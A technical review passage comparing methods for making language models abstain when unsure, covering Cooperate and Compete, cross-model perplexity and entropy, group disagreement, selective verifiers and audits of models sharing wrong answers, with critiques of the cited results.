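In 2024, Feng and colleagues designed two abstention procedures, Cooperate and Compete. In one of their example questions, a company has a $6,000 utility bill for 16 May to 15 June, which it pays on 1 July, and an $8,000 bill for 16 June to 15 July, which it pays on 1 August. The task is to work out the liability it should report on 30 June. The model chose $7,000, but the right answer is $10,000, the unpaid $6,000 plus half of the $8,000.

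Cooperate works like peer review:

1. Three reviewers read the question and the answer, and each writes a comment.
2. A judge model reads the comments and decides whether the answer is true or false.
3. If the judge chooses "false", the system abstains.

The reviewers can be other models or the same model prompted three times, each time first writing a passage of factual, commonsense or mathematical knowledge about the question. In the same-model version, all three reviewers rejected $7,000 and two recommended $6,000. The judge agreed that $7,000 was wrong, so the system abstained. Abstaining was the right decision, although no reviewer had found the right amount. A reviewer only has to recognise a wrong answer, which can be easier than producing the correct one.

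Compete tests whether the model keeps its answer under pressure:

1. The system picks a rival answer, which in a multiple-choice test is one of the other options at random.
2. Another model writes a passage supporting the rival.
3. The first model answers the question again with this passage in the prompt and permission to ignore anything wrong in it. The prompt doesn't include its earlier answer.
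4. The system repeats this with other rivals, three in all by default, and abstains if the answer changes in most of the trials.

Here a passage in favour of $6,000 was enough to make the model switch.

Two other published examples show how the procedures can fail. A model correctly answered that Chino kills Tony in *West Side Story*, but two of the three reviewers named Bernardo instead and the judge rejected the answer. In a Compete trial about how long a day lasts on the Moon, the model was given a passage in support of 18 years and kept its answer of 24 hours. The right answer is 29 Earth days, but the trial counted in favour of 24 hours because the alternative was even less plausible.

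### High accuracy on few answers

Feng and colleagues compared the two procedures with 11 methods that don't use collaboration, including token probability, stated confidence, hidden-state probes, fine-tuning and self-consistency. They used three 2023 models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5) and four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), Knowledge Crosswords (missing names in a network of linked facts), HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and a test of recognising propaganda techniques in news articles.

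That makes 12 combinations of model and dataset. Cooperate or Compete had the best reliable accuracy in 9 of them, and the average improvement over the strongest baseline was 10.1%. The paper's abstract gives a different headline, an improvement of up to 19.3%, and attaches it to abstain accuracy. The choice of measure matters because the two can rank the methods in opposite orders, as they do for ChatGPT on MMLU:

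| Method | Reliable accuracy | Abstain accuracy | Answer rate | Overall error rate | Right answers declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 0.947 | 0.602 | 34% | 2% | 38% |
| Cooperate, same model | 0.841 | 0.726 | 64% | 10% | 17% |
| Cooperate, other models | 0.780 | 0.660 | 65% | 14% | 20% |
| Token probability | 0.774 | 0.715 | 77% | 17% | 11% |
| Self-consistency threshold | 0.766 | 0.743 | 80% | 19% | 7% |

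*The last three columns are shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores.*

Without abstaining, ChatGPT would have got about 70 of every 100 questions right. Compete withheld 38 of those right answers to reduce the wrong answers to 2. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer earns 1 point, Compete scores higher than the self-consistency threshold whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 1.7 points.

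These results compare each method at only one answer rate, so they don't show that Compete ranks answers better than self-consistency does. Feng and colleagues tuned the self-consistency threshold for abstain accuracy. A stricter threshold would also have given fewer answers, probably with fewer mistakes among them.

The wording of the prompt also matters more than they suggest. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, Compete had a reliable accuracy of 0.735, against 0.709 for the strongest baseline. They then tried three paraphrases of the prompt and got 0.672, 0.698 and 0.655. They call this relatively robust, but all three scores are below the baseline's.

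Reviews from other models helped the two weaker models but hurt the strongest. On MMLU, replacing same-model reviewers with other models raised reliable accuracy from 0.571 to 0.688 for Mistral-7B and from 0.615 to 0.694 for LLaMA2-70B, but lowered it from 0.841 to 0.780 for ChatGPT. The reviewers probably came from these same three models. If so, Mistral-7B could draw on ChatGPT's knowledge, while ChatGPT had only weaker reviewers. The benefit would then come from access to a stronger model, which a developer could use to answer the questions directly.

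### Ambiguous questions, elections, retrieval and reasoning steps

Feng and colleagues also tested the methods on two sets of questions on which a model should always abstain. One contains ambiguous questions, and the other asks about elections held in 2023, which the models could not have learned about if their training data ended earlier. Compete abstained most often on average, but this is weak evidence that it abstains at the right times. Any method that abstains a lot will score well when no question is answerable, and Compete abstained on two thirds of ordinary MMLU questions.

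With Mistral-7B, the methods tended to abstain less often on questions about elections in Africa and Asia than elsewhere. Feng and colleagues raise this as a fairness problem, since people in Africa and Asia would receive more invented results. The test set had only 200 questions, so each continent had few.

In another experiment, the system searched Wikipedia only when it would otherwise have abstained. It then tried again with the retrieved document and abstained if the new answer also failed the check. With Compete and Mistral-7B, this reduced wrong answers by at least 21%, and the largest reduction in the experiment was 57%. The systems used for comparison appear to have answered every question, so some of the reduction comes from abstention rather than better information. Retrieved documents can also interfere with the check. When every MMLU question came with one, the reliable accuracy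 of stated confidence fell from 0.648 to 0.515, while that of Compete fell only from 0.735 to 0.720.

The last test used questions that take three steps to answer, with a decision at each step about whether to abstain. The final error rate was 67–81% lower with Cooperate and Compete than with the strongest baselines. Feng and colleagues report that in 73.4% of cases, Compete abstained on the same number of steps as the model got wrong. This doesn't show that Compete found the faulty steps, because abstaining on the first step when only the third was wrong would count as a match.

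### Cost and the missing guarantee

Same-model Cooperate takes eight requests per question: one answer, three knowledge passages, three reviews and a judgement. For Compete, Feng and colleagues list two requests plus one to each other model, which seems to cover a single challenge. Three challenges bring the total to seven, with one initial answer, three passages and three further answers. They count six requests for self-consistency with five samples, so the three methods differ only modestly in the number of requests. Cross-examination takes more, since an examiner asks six or seven questions on average and the strongest version repeats the examination three times.

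Feng and colleagues suggest that a few small models could supervise a very large one with little extra computation. Compete would save less computation than they suggest, because the large model has to answer again after every challenge. ChatGPT's results with other models as reviewers also give little support for the idea.

Neither procedure needs a calibration set, which is useful when labelled questions are scarce or come from the wrong subject. The fine-tuned baseline, for instance, lost as much as 33.8% of its abstain accuracy when the researchers trained it on one dataset or model and tested it on another. But without labelled questions, neither procedure can guarantee a limit on the error rate. The rule "abstain if most challenges succeed" stays the same however often the resulting answers are wrong.

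A developer can add a guarantee by testing the rule on labelled questions. The rule has no threshold to search for, so the simple binomial bound applies. ChatGPT with Compete answered about 342 of the 1,000 MMLU test questions and got about 18 wrong. If the developer had chosen Compete beforehand, this result would show with 95% confidence that the error rate among its answers is below about 8% on questions from the same source. A 5% limit would need a stricter rule, such as answering only if the model keeps its answer after all three challenges. The number of challenges after which it keeps its answer can take only four values, so the developer would have few thresholds to choose from. Feng and colleagues also compute a finer score from the model's answer probabilities after each challenge, and conformal calibration could set a threshold on that score.

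### Results on newer models

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, ran both procedures on nine datasets with four newer open models, including phi-4 and gpt-oss-120b. A single model filled every role, so the procedures could not draw on a second model's knowledge. Abstain accuracy averaged 0.576 for Compete and 0.558 for both Cooperate and token probability. Compete was more accurate than token probability on three of the models but less accurate on the fourth, a reasoning model from DeepSeek (0.515 versus 0.603).

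The paper's own method averaged about 0.73, also with a single model answering. The model writes out its reasoning, then reconstructs the question from that reasoning alone. If the reconstruction differs from the original, the model has probably answered a different question, and the system abstains.

Some of the baseline scores look too low, however. With phi-4, the token-probability threshold had an abstain accuracy of 0.303 on Quail, a reading test. Answering every question would give a score equal to the model's accuracy, and declining every question would give one minus that, so the better of these two policies always scores at least 0.5. A threshold chosen on similar questions should not do much worse. The gap between the new method and the older ones may therefore partly reflect how well the researchers tuned the older ones.

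Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, included Feng and colleagues' collaboration method among their baselines. These are the results on a version of MMLU in which about half the questions have no valid answer:

| Model | Plain prompt | Self-consistency | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% / 42% | 86% / 50% | 74% / 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% / 31% | 83% / 36% | 63% / 54% |
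| Mistral-NeMo | 59% / 10% | 60% / 10% | 49% / 32% |

*Share of answerable questions answered correctly / share of unanswerable questions declined.*

With all three models, collaboration showed the same trade-off as in 2024. It declined many more of the unanswerable questions but lost many right answers. On both kinds of question combined, it scored about the same as self-consistency for GPT-4.1 (68.7% against 68.2%), slightly lower for Llama and higher for Mistral-NeMo. Unanswerable questions also differ from knowledge gaps, so the results are little evidence of whether collaboration catches factual mistakes.

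*Collaboration among Multiple Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (2025) describes a successor called counterfactual debate, in which a critic model always disagrees with the assistant. This method lost fewer correct answers than its predecessor. With GPT-4.1, it answered 86% of answerable questions correctly and declined 58% of unanswerable ones. With Llama, it answered 76% correctly and declined 38%, losing some correct answers for a small gain in abstention.

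### Whether giving way reveals ignorance

Compete treats a changed answer as a sign that the model was unsure, but a model may also change its answer because it gives too much weight to contradicting information.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this with questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. After a model had answered, a second prompt said that another model of known accuracy had chosen one of the options. (The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could vary its accuracy and advice freely.) Suppose the first model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the confidence should fall to

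$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%,$$

so the model should keep its answer. In the experiments, models gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't justify.

The models also changed an answer less often when the prompt showed that they had given it. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the prompt showed its earlier choice and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it. Compete hides the earlier answer, which probably makes models change their answers more often. Showing it might help models keep some right answers, but it could also make them keep wrong ones.

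Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to Compete in *Who Flips?*. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU that a model had answered correctly and presented the model with an argument for a wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned its correct answer in 17.5% of these challenges, GPT-5.1 in 23.4%, Llama-3.3-70B in 75.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in 97.3%. The models knew the answer at least in the sense that they had just given it, so giving way often doesn't indicate a knowledge gap.

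Some correct answers are lucky guesses, and a model should give those up easily. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that answers originally worded with more hedging were more likely to change under challenge, which suggests that changing an answer carries some information about confidence. How much depends on whether wrong answers change more often than right ones, but they challenged only right answers. The information must be slight for Llama-3.1-8B, because even if it abandoned every wrong answer after a single challenge, wrong answers would change less than 3 percentage points more often than right ones.

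The rate also varied by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes, so a system using Compete's fixed majority rule would withhold correct answers much more often in some subjects than in others.

Models were no more persuaded by another model's arguments than by their own. On average, they abandoned a right answer in 48.6% of challenges when another model had written the argument and 50.2% when they had written it themselves. Which model was challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in these rates, and which model wrote the argument accounted for 12%. If the same holds for wrong answers, Compete would work about as well with one model as with several.

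## Direct comparisons of cross-model and single-model confidence signals

Cross-examination and Compete show the first model text from another model, and the first model may then change its answer for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Other methods compute a confidence score from the second model's answers or probabilities without showing them to the first model. These methods are mainly meant to catch confident mistakes that a model repeats in every sample.

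In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted these mistakes, calling an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's first answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, and from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46. The definition of a self-consistent error nearly guarantees the second result, because it selects errors whose samples don't vary in meaning.

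Some measures drawn from a single model can still help detect its confident errors. In the same test, a hidden-state probe reached 0.79 on self-consistent errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model gave at least 95% confidence. On these answers, self-consistency was close to chance, at 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, but the entropy of the model's own token probabilities scored 0.686 and 0.732. A second model therefore has to do better than the probe and token entropy, not just self-consistency.

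Comparing answers across models may help detect errors that one model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the Llama model is five times as large, so the low overlap may be partly because it answers more questions correctly.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

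*Epistemic* uncertainty about an answer comes from missing knowledge, and learning the fact would remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even with full knowledge, for example when the question is ambiguous. The answer to "Who won the World Cup?" depends on the sport and year. A model that lacks the fact should answer "I don't know", but a model given an ambiguous question like this one should ask which tournament the user means.

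Self-consistency can fall because the model doesn't know the answer or because the question is ambiguous. For example, a model's answers vary if it invents a new birthday each time, but also if it picks a different World Cup each time it is asked who won. Cross-model disagreement has the same limitation, since two models may name different winners because one is wrong or because they interpreted the question differently. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that existing uncertainty scores work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones.

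Rewriting the question can separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), a model answers several clarified versions of a question, such as one for each tournament. Disagreement between the versions indicates ambiguity, while uncertainty that remains within a single version indicates missing knowledge. Most of the comparisons below avoid the problem by using questions with one right answer.

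### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

*SAC3* (2023), an early cross-model method, sampled answers from a second model and checked them against the first model's. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the second model, the verifier, read the first model's answer instead of writing its own. A single pass gives the probability that the verifier would have assigned to each token. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) averages these probabilities on a logarithmic scale and inverts the result:

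$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability for a token given the question and the earlier tokens. Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability at each position, over every token $w$ in its vocabulary:

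$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})\log p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A high value of either suggests an error. In Gorbett and Jana's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives that answer a low probability. Suppose the answer consists of two tokens, "19" and "42". The verifier gives "19" a probability of 0.98. For the second token, it gives probabilities of 0.95 to "41", 0.02 to "42" and 0.03 to one other token. The perplexity of "1942" is $(0.98 \times 0.02)^{-1/2} \approx 7.1$, compared with about 1.04 for "1941".

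The cross-model entropy is the same for both years, about 0.17 if a single token has the remaining 0.02 probability at the first position. Entropy at each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the last token of an answer never affects the score. For a one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, cross-model entropy doesn't depend on the answer, so it measures the verifier's uncertainty about the question, which isn't really disagreement.

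Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. They compared the cross-model scores with the entropy and perplexity of the generator, the model that wrote the answer.

| Test | Generator's entropy | Generator's perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
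| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

*Mean AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs of generator and verifier.*

Cross-model perplexity had a clear advantage only on MMLU. On TriviaQA without a passage, the purest test of factual recall among the four benchmarks, the generator's own entropy did best on average.

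Some model pairs did much worse than the averages suggest. On TriviaQA with a passage, Llama-3-8B's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.772 for cross-model perplexity with Qwen-7B as verifier. For Mistral-7B with the same verifier, cross-model perplexity scored 0.421, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Cross-model perplexity can be high even for a correct answer, because the verifier may assign more probability to a different wording of the same fact. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to wording, and it reached 0.922 with Mistral as the verifier for Llama-3-8B.

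The Llama figures warrant some caution, however, because Llama-3-8B answered 67% of questions correctly without a passage but only 43% with one, when the passage should have helped. Gorbett and Jana limited TriviaQA answers to eight tokens, so many replies may have been cut off before they reached the answer. If so, the scores partly detected badly formatted replies rather than knowledge gaps.

These scores also work less well on long chains of reasoning, perhaps because averaging over hundreds of tokens can hide one bad step. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts the tokens at which two models' probabilities differ strongly. If the answering model's probabilities are unavailable, the method compares two outside models from the same family.

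### A different model or a better one

Gorbett and Jana argue that a second model helps because its mistakes are different, even if it is no more accurate. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity did about as well whether the gap in accuracy between the two models was small or large, and they conclude that diversity matters more than capability. A verifier that was always right would also give an excellent confidence score, but a developer who had one should use its answers and drop the first model.

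Grouping their 15 pairs by the verifier's own accuracy gives a different picture:

| Verifier | Accuracy on MMLU | Pairs | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 72% | 6 | 0.79 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 5 | 0.77 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Three weaker models | 42–56% | 4 | 0.57 | 0.56–0.58 |

*AUROC of cross-model perplexity, calculated from the published results for each pair.*

The gap in accuracy between two models is a poor measure of how well one can judge the other's answers, because the gap can be large even when both models are inaccurate. Gemma-270M answers 24% of MMLU questions correctly, no better than guessing, and Llama-1B answers 43% correctly. Llama-1B is 19 points more accurate but still judges Gemma's answers poorly (0.564).

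Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B both get 56% of MMLU right, so using OLMo as Mistral's verifier is the cleanest test of whether a different model helps when it isn't more accurate. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.584 for this pair, well below the 0.720 of Mistral's own entropy. The verifier also didn't have to come from a different family to get a good result. For Qwen-0.5B's answers, the score was 0.841 with the larger Qwen as verifier and 0.749 with Llama-3-8B. No pair had a verifier less accurate than the generator, so the experiment can't show whether weak models could check a strong one.

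The highest score on MMLU, 0.896, comes from two models of similar size, OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B, though Qwen-7B is 15 points more accurate. The comparison with OLMo's token entropy also makes the two-model score look better than it should, because token entropy was at chance (0.503). Semantic entropy over ten of OLMo's own samples scored 0.695.

Tan and colleagues varied the verifier's size and model family separately. They trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states as it read Qwen2.5-7B's answers, then combined it with a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. On a test with only self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen verifier and to 0.845 with a Llama of the same size. With verifiers of about 70 billion parameters, it rose to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. Switching from Qwen to Llama added about 0.01 at either size, while moving from the smaller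 to the larger verifier added more than 0.03 in either family.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found an advantage for the stronger model. After training, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. The answering model's own signals can still be useful. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that, overall, a model's hidden states predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. However, where the models' predictions conflicted, its own states were more informative on factual tasks, but not in maths.

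### Semantic disagreement among models of similar size

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meanings of sampled answers, so they don't need token probabilities. A sentence-embedding model converts each answer to a list of numbers, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine between their lists. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models. The three scores are

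$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{own}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \bar{s}_{\text{own}} - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}.$$

AU, EU and TU stand for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty, and TU is the sum of the other two. A confident model whose answers conflict with the group's might have $\bar{s}_{\text{own}} = 0.95$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}} = 0.40$, which gives AU = 0.05, EU = 0.55 and TU = 0.60. If the model's own answers varied more, so that $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ was 0.45, EU would fall to 0.05 and TU would stay at 0.60.

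The names AU and EU don't match the two sources of uncertainty very well. A model that guesses a different birthday each time has high AU and may have low EU, even though its uncertainty comes from a missing fact. This is also why EU is a poor score by itself, with a mean AUROC of 0.60 on TriviaQA. EU is most useful among answers with very low AU, where Hamidieh and colleagues found that wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones. TU avoids this problem because $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ cancels out, leaving only disagreement with the group.

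The main experiment used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. Each method used ten samples per question, which came from one model for AU and from all five models, two each, for TU. For Mistral-7B, the mean AUROC over eight datasets was 0.718 for TU and 0.617 for AU. The best of the other baselines scored 0.639, and semantic entropy scored 0.584. With all models and datasets pooled, TU's advantage was smaller, 0.746 against 0.707.

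Some of the largest gains in AUROC are based on very few mistakes. Each dataset had only 100 questions, and each model got just three to nine wrong on both CoQA (questions within a conversation) and German-to-English translation. The gain on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, averaged 0.15 and is better supported, because each model made about 30 to 40 mistakes.

The effect on accuracy was small. With 80% of questions answered, replacing AU with TU raised accuracy on those questions from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

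Disagreement between models is most useful for detecting errors when a question has one right answer that the models phrase similarly. Two good summaries of the same text can differ widely, so a high TU in summarisation may not indicate an error. TU can also detect errors less well than AU for the best model in a group, because weaker models disagree with its right answers. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its AUROC fell from 0.727 with AU to 0.626 with TU.

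These results are better evidence than the perplexity experiment that differences between models can help. On TriviaQA, TU beat AU even when the model under test was Qwen2.5-32B and the others had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Replacing the other companies' models with slightly altered copies of the same model gave smaller gains overall. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where TU scored 0.70 against AU's 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.58 against 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now far behind the leading ones, and none of the comparisons described here that have published scores includes a leading model from 2026.

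### Equal samples and equal cost

More samples from one model don't seem to provide the same information as samples from several models. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues increased the number of samples for AU from 5 to 20, and its mean AUROC over the five models stayed below 0.78. TU reached 0.89 with one sample from each model. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because TU reached only 0.82 in the main results, which used the same dataset and models with two samples from each model, and Hamidieh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

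Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, set a harder test. They drew 40 answers per question, either all from one model or evenly from a group, chose the most common answer and used semantic entropy as the confidence score. Their pool had 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters, and their hardest baseline was the best single member of each group. Among 586 groups of strong, evenly matched models, the group's AUROC was on average 1.8% higher than the best member's and 5.6% higher than the median member's. (These are relative changes, so 1.8% would raise 0.80 to about 0.81.)

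The group beat its best member in 92% of these cases, although the groups overlap heavily, so these aren't 586 independent tests. When Till and colleagues selected groups only for similar ability, without requiring strong models, the figure fell to 68%. Weaker models more often disagreed with correct answers. Pooling therefore gives a developer some protection against choosing a poor model, but little benefit if they already know which model is best for the task.

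Pooling can also cost less per question, since cheaper models supply some of the samples that would otherwise come from the most expensive one. For models of equal size, the running time depends on the hardware. On one graphics processor, Hamidieh and colleagues needed 244 seconds to draw ten samples from one model and 392 seconds to draw two from each of five models, with most of the extra time spent loading models. They report that running five processors in parallel cut the time to 78 seconds, but this uses about the same total processor time, and a single model could also run on five processors.

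Gorbett and Jana's method takes little compute because the verifier reads all the tokens of an answer at once instead of writing its own answer one token at a time. On MMLU an answer is one token, so this advantage disappears. A simpler score, whether the verifier chooses the same option, had an average AUROC of 0.756 there, against 0.749 for cross-model perplexity, leaving out pairs with nearly equal accuracy. On GSM8K, where writing an answer takes much longer, agreement scored 0.898 and cross-model perplexity 0.623. However, most of the verifiers were far better at maths than the generators, so it would often have been better to use the verifiers' own answers.

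The same comparison included semantic entropy over ten samples from the generator. On TriviaQA without a passage, it scored 0.804, slightly above the 0.789 for agreement with a verifier. Which method needs the most computation depends on which model is larger, although Gorbett and Jana list semantic entropy as needing the most. Ten samples from Qwen-0.5B take less arithmetic than one answer of the same length from Qwen-7B, not counting the computation needed to group the samples by meaning.

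### Consulting a verifier selectively

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how well any self-consistency score could predict a model's errors. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the agreement between every pair of the model's samples, and found that existing scores already performed nearly as well as the network. Adding the agreement between the model's samples and a verifier's improved the network's predictions, even with some verifiers weaker than the model they checked.

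To save computation, they consult the verifier only on some questions:

1. The first model answers ten times, and the system measures the average disagreement among the answers.
2. If disagreement is below a lower threshold, the system accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the system rejects it.
3. In between, the verifier answers ten times, and the system accepts or rejects the first model's answer according to how well the two sets agree.

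The experiments covered 20 model pairs drawn from five models, with thresholds chosen on 400 labelled questions. With Llama-3-70B as verifier, consulting it more often raised AUROC by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Keeping 95% of the gain required consulting it on 72–87% of questions, a modest saving, while keeping 70% required 40–49%. When Llama-3-70B was the model under test and the much weaker Llama-2-13B was the verifier, an intermediate number of consultations worked best.

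The additional computation, relative to self-consistency alone, is roughly

$$\frac{p\,N_v}{N_t},$$

where $p$ is the share of questions sent to the verifier, and $N_v$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of parameters in the verifier and the first model. Sending 43% of questions from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter verifier adds 4.3 times the original cost. Sending half the questions from a 70-billion-parameter model to one with 13 billion adds only about 9%.

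Accepting every answer with high self-consistency lets through confident mistakes, which Hamidieh and colleagues found are the mistakes that cross-model disagreement catches best. The two results are compatible, because AUROC covers all answers and confident mistakes may be a small share of them. Confident mistakes matter more for abstention under a strict error limit. A system that would decline low-confidence answers anyway should use its verifier calls on the answers it is about to give. The rule by Xue and colleagues allows this if the developer sets the lower threshold to zero, but their averages over many thresholds don't show how well it would work.

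| Signal | Access needed | Extra model calls per question | Best-supported use | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Answering model's token probabilities | None | Short factual answers | Confident mistakes, unusual wording |
| Self-consistency or semantic entropy | Text only | About 10 samples | Guesses that vary | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Hidden-state probe | Activations and labelled questions | None | Some repeated mistakes | Subjects unlike its training data |
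| Cross-model perplexity | Verifier's token probabilities | 1 reading | Multiple choice with an accurate verifier | Verifiers that know no more, unexpected wording |
| Cross-model entropy | Verifier's token probabilities | 1 reading | Questions with a supporting passage | The last token of the answer |
| Agreement with a verifier's answer | Text only | 1 answer | Maths with a stronger verifier | Shared mistakes |
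| Semantic disagreement in a group | Text only | 5–10 samples in total | Questions with one right answer, models of similar ability | Several valid answers, shared mistakes |
| Selective use of a verifier | Text and labelled questions | 10 samples, plus 10 from the verifier on some questions | Saving part of a verifier's cost | Confident mistakes that it accepts unchecked |

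## Audits of how often models agree on wrong answers

Comparing models cannot detect a mistake that all of them make. How far a developer can trust agreement therefore depends on how often models are wrong on the same question, and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, each is right 70% of the time, and the system answers only when they agree. If their errors are independent and fall evenly on the three wrong options, an agreed answer is right about 94% of the time:

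1. Both models are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions.
2. Both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They pick the same wrong option a third of the time, which is 3% of all questions.
3. They agree on 49% + 3% = 52% of questions, and 49/52 is 94.2%.

Now suppose both are wrong on 20% of questions and then pick the same wrong option 60% of the time:

1. At least one model is wrong on 30% + 30% − 20% = 40% of questions, so both are right on 60%.
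2. They share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%.
3. They agree on 72% of questions, and 60/72 is 83.3%.

Agreement still helps, since either model alone is right only 70% of the time. But the overall error rate is 12% instead of 3%. The answer rate has also risen from 52% to 72%, so a developer without labelled questions might think the pair was working unusually well.

In general, if the two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, are both wrong on a share $w$ of questions, and then give the same wrong answer a share $s$ of the time,

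$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 - 1 + w}{a_1 + a_2 - 1 + w + ws}.$$

Two models can have a high $w$ without having anything in common. Suppose half the questions are easy (95% right) and half are hard (45% right), so each model is right 70% of the time. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both models are wrong on about 15% of questions instead of 9%, because the errors concentrate on the hard ones. The value of $s$ matters most for open questions, where two models inventing answers independently would almost never invent the same one. Any substantial agreement on wrong answers must then come from something the models share.

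### Two leaderboards and a faulty test

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured $s$ on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On the first, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. On the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time. Picking wrong options at random would give 13% on the first, where most questions have ten options, and 33% on the second, where they have four. Agreement was therefore further above chance on the first leaderboard, even though the rate was lower.

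More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a regression on the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the first leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared base architecture 8.

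Agreement between strong models is not necessarily less reliable, because strong models are both wrong on fewer questions. If two models are each right on 90% of questions, are both wrong on 7%, and pick the same wrong option 80% of the time when both are wrong, their agreed answers are still right 94% of the time.

The questions that strong models miss are also unusual. They probably include more options that look right and more wrong reference answers. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found some such cases in an early audit of 37 models on MMLU-Pro. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, by a median of 13 standard deviations. This is only about 6 percentage points, because the typical pair had about 4,600 questions that both models missed.

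All 37 models were wrong on 160 questions. They all chose the same option on one of these, and 36 of the 37 did on six other questions. In six of these seven cases, the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Checking questions on which nearly all models give the same "wrong" answer can therefore be a good way to find mistakes in a test. However, Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and the models' wrong answers were more spread out on most of the 160 questions.

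### Ding's audit of self-consistency

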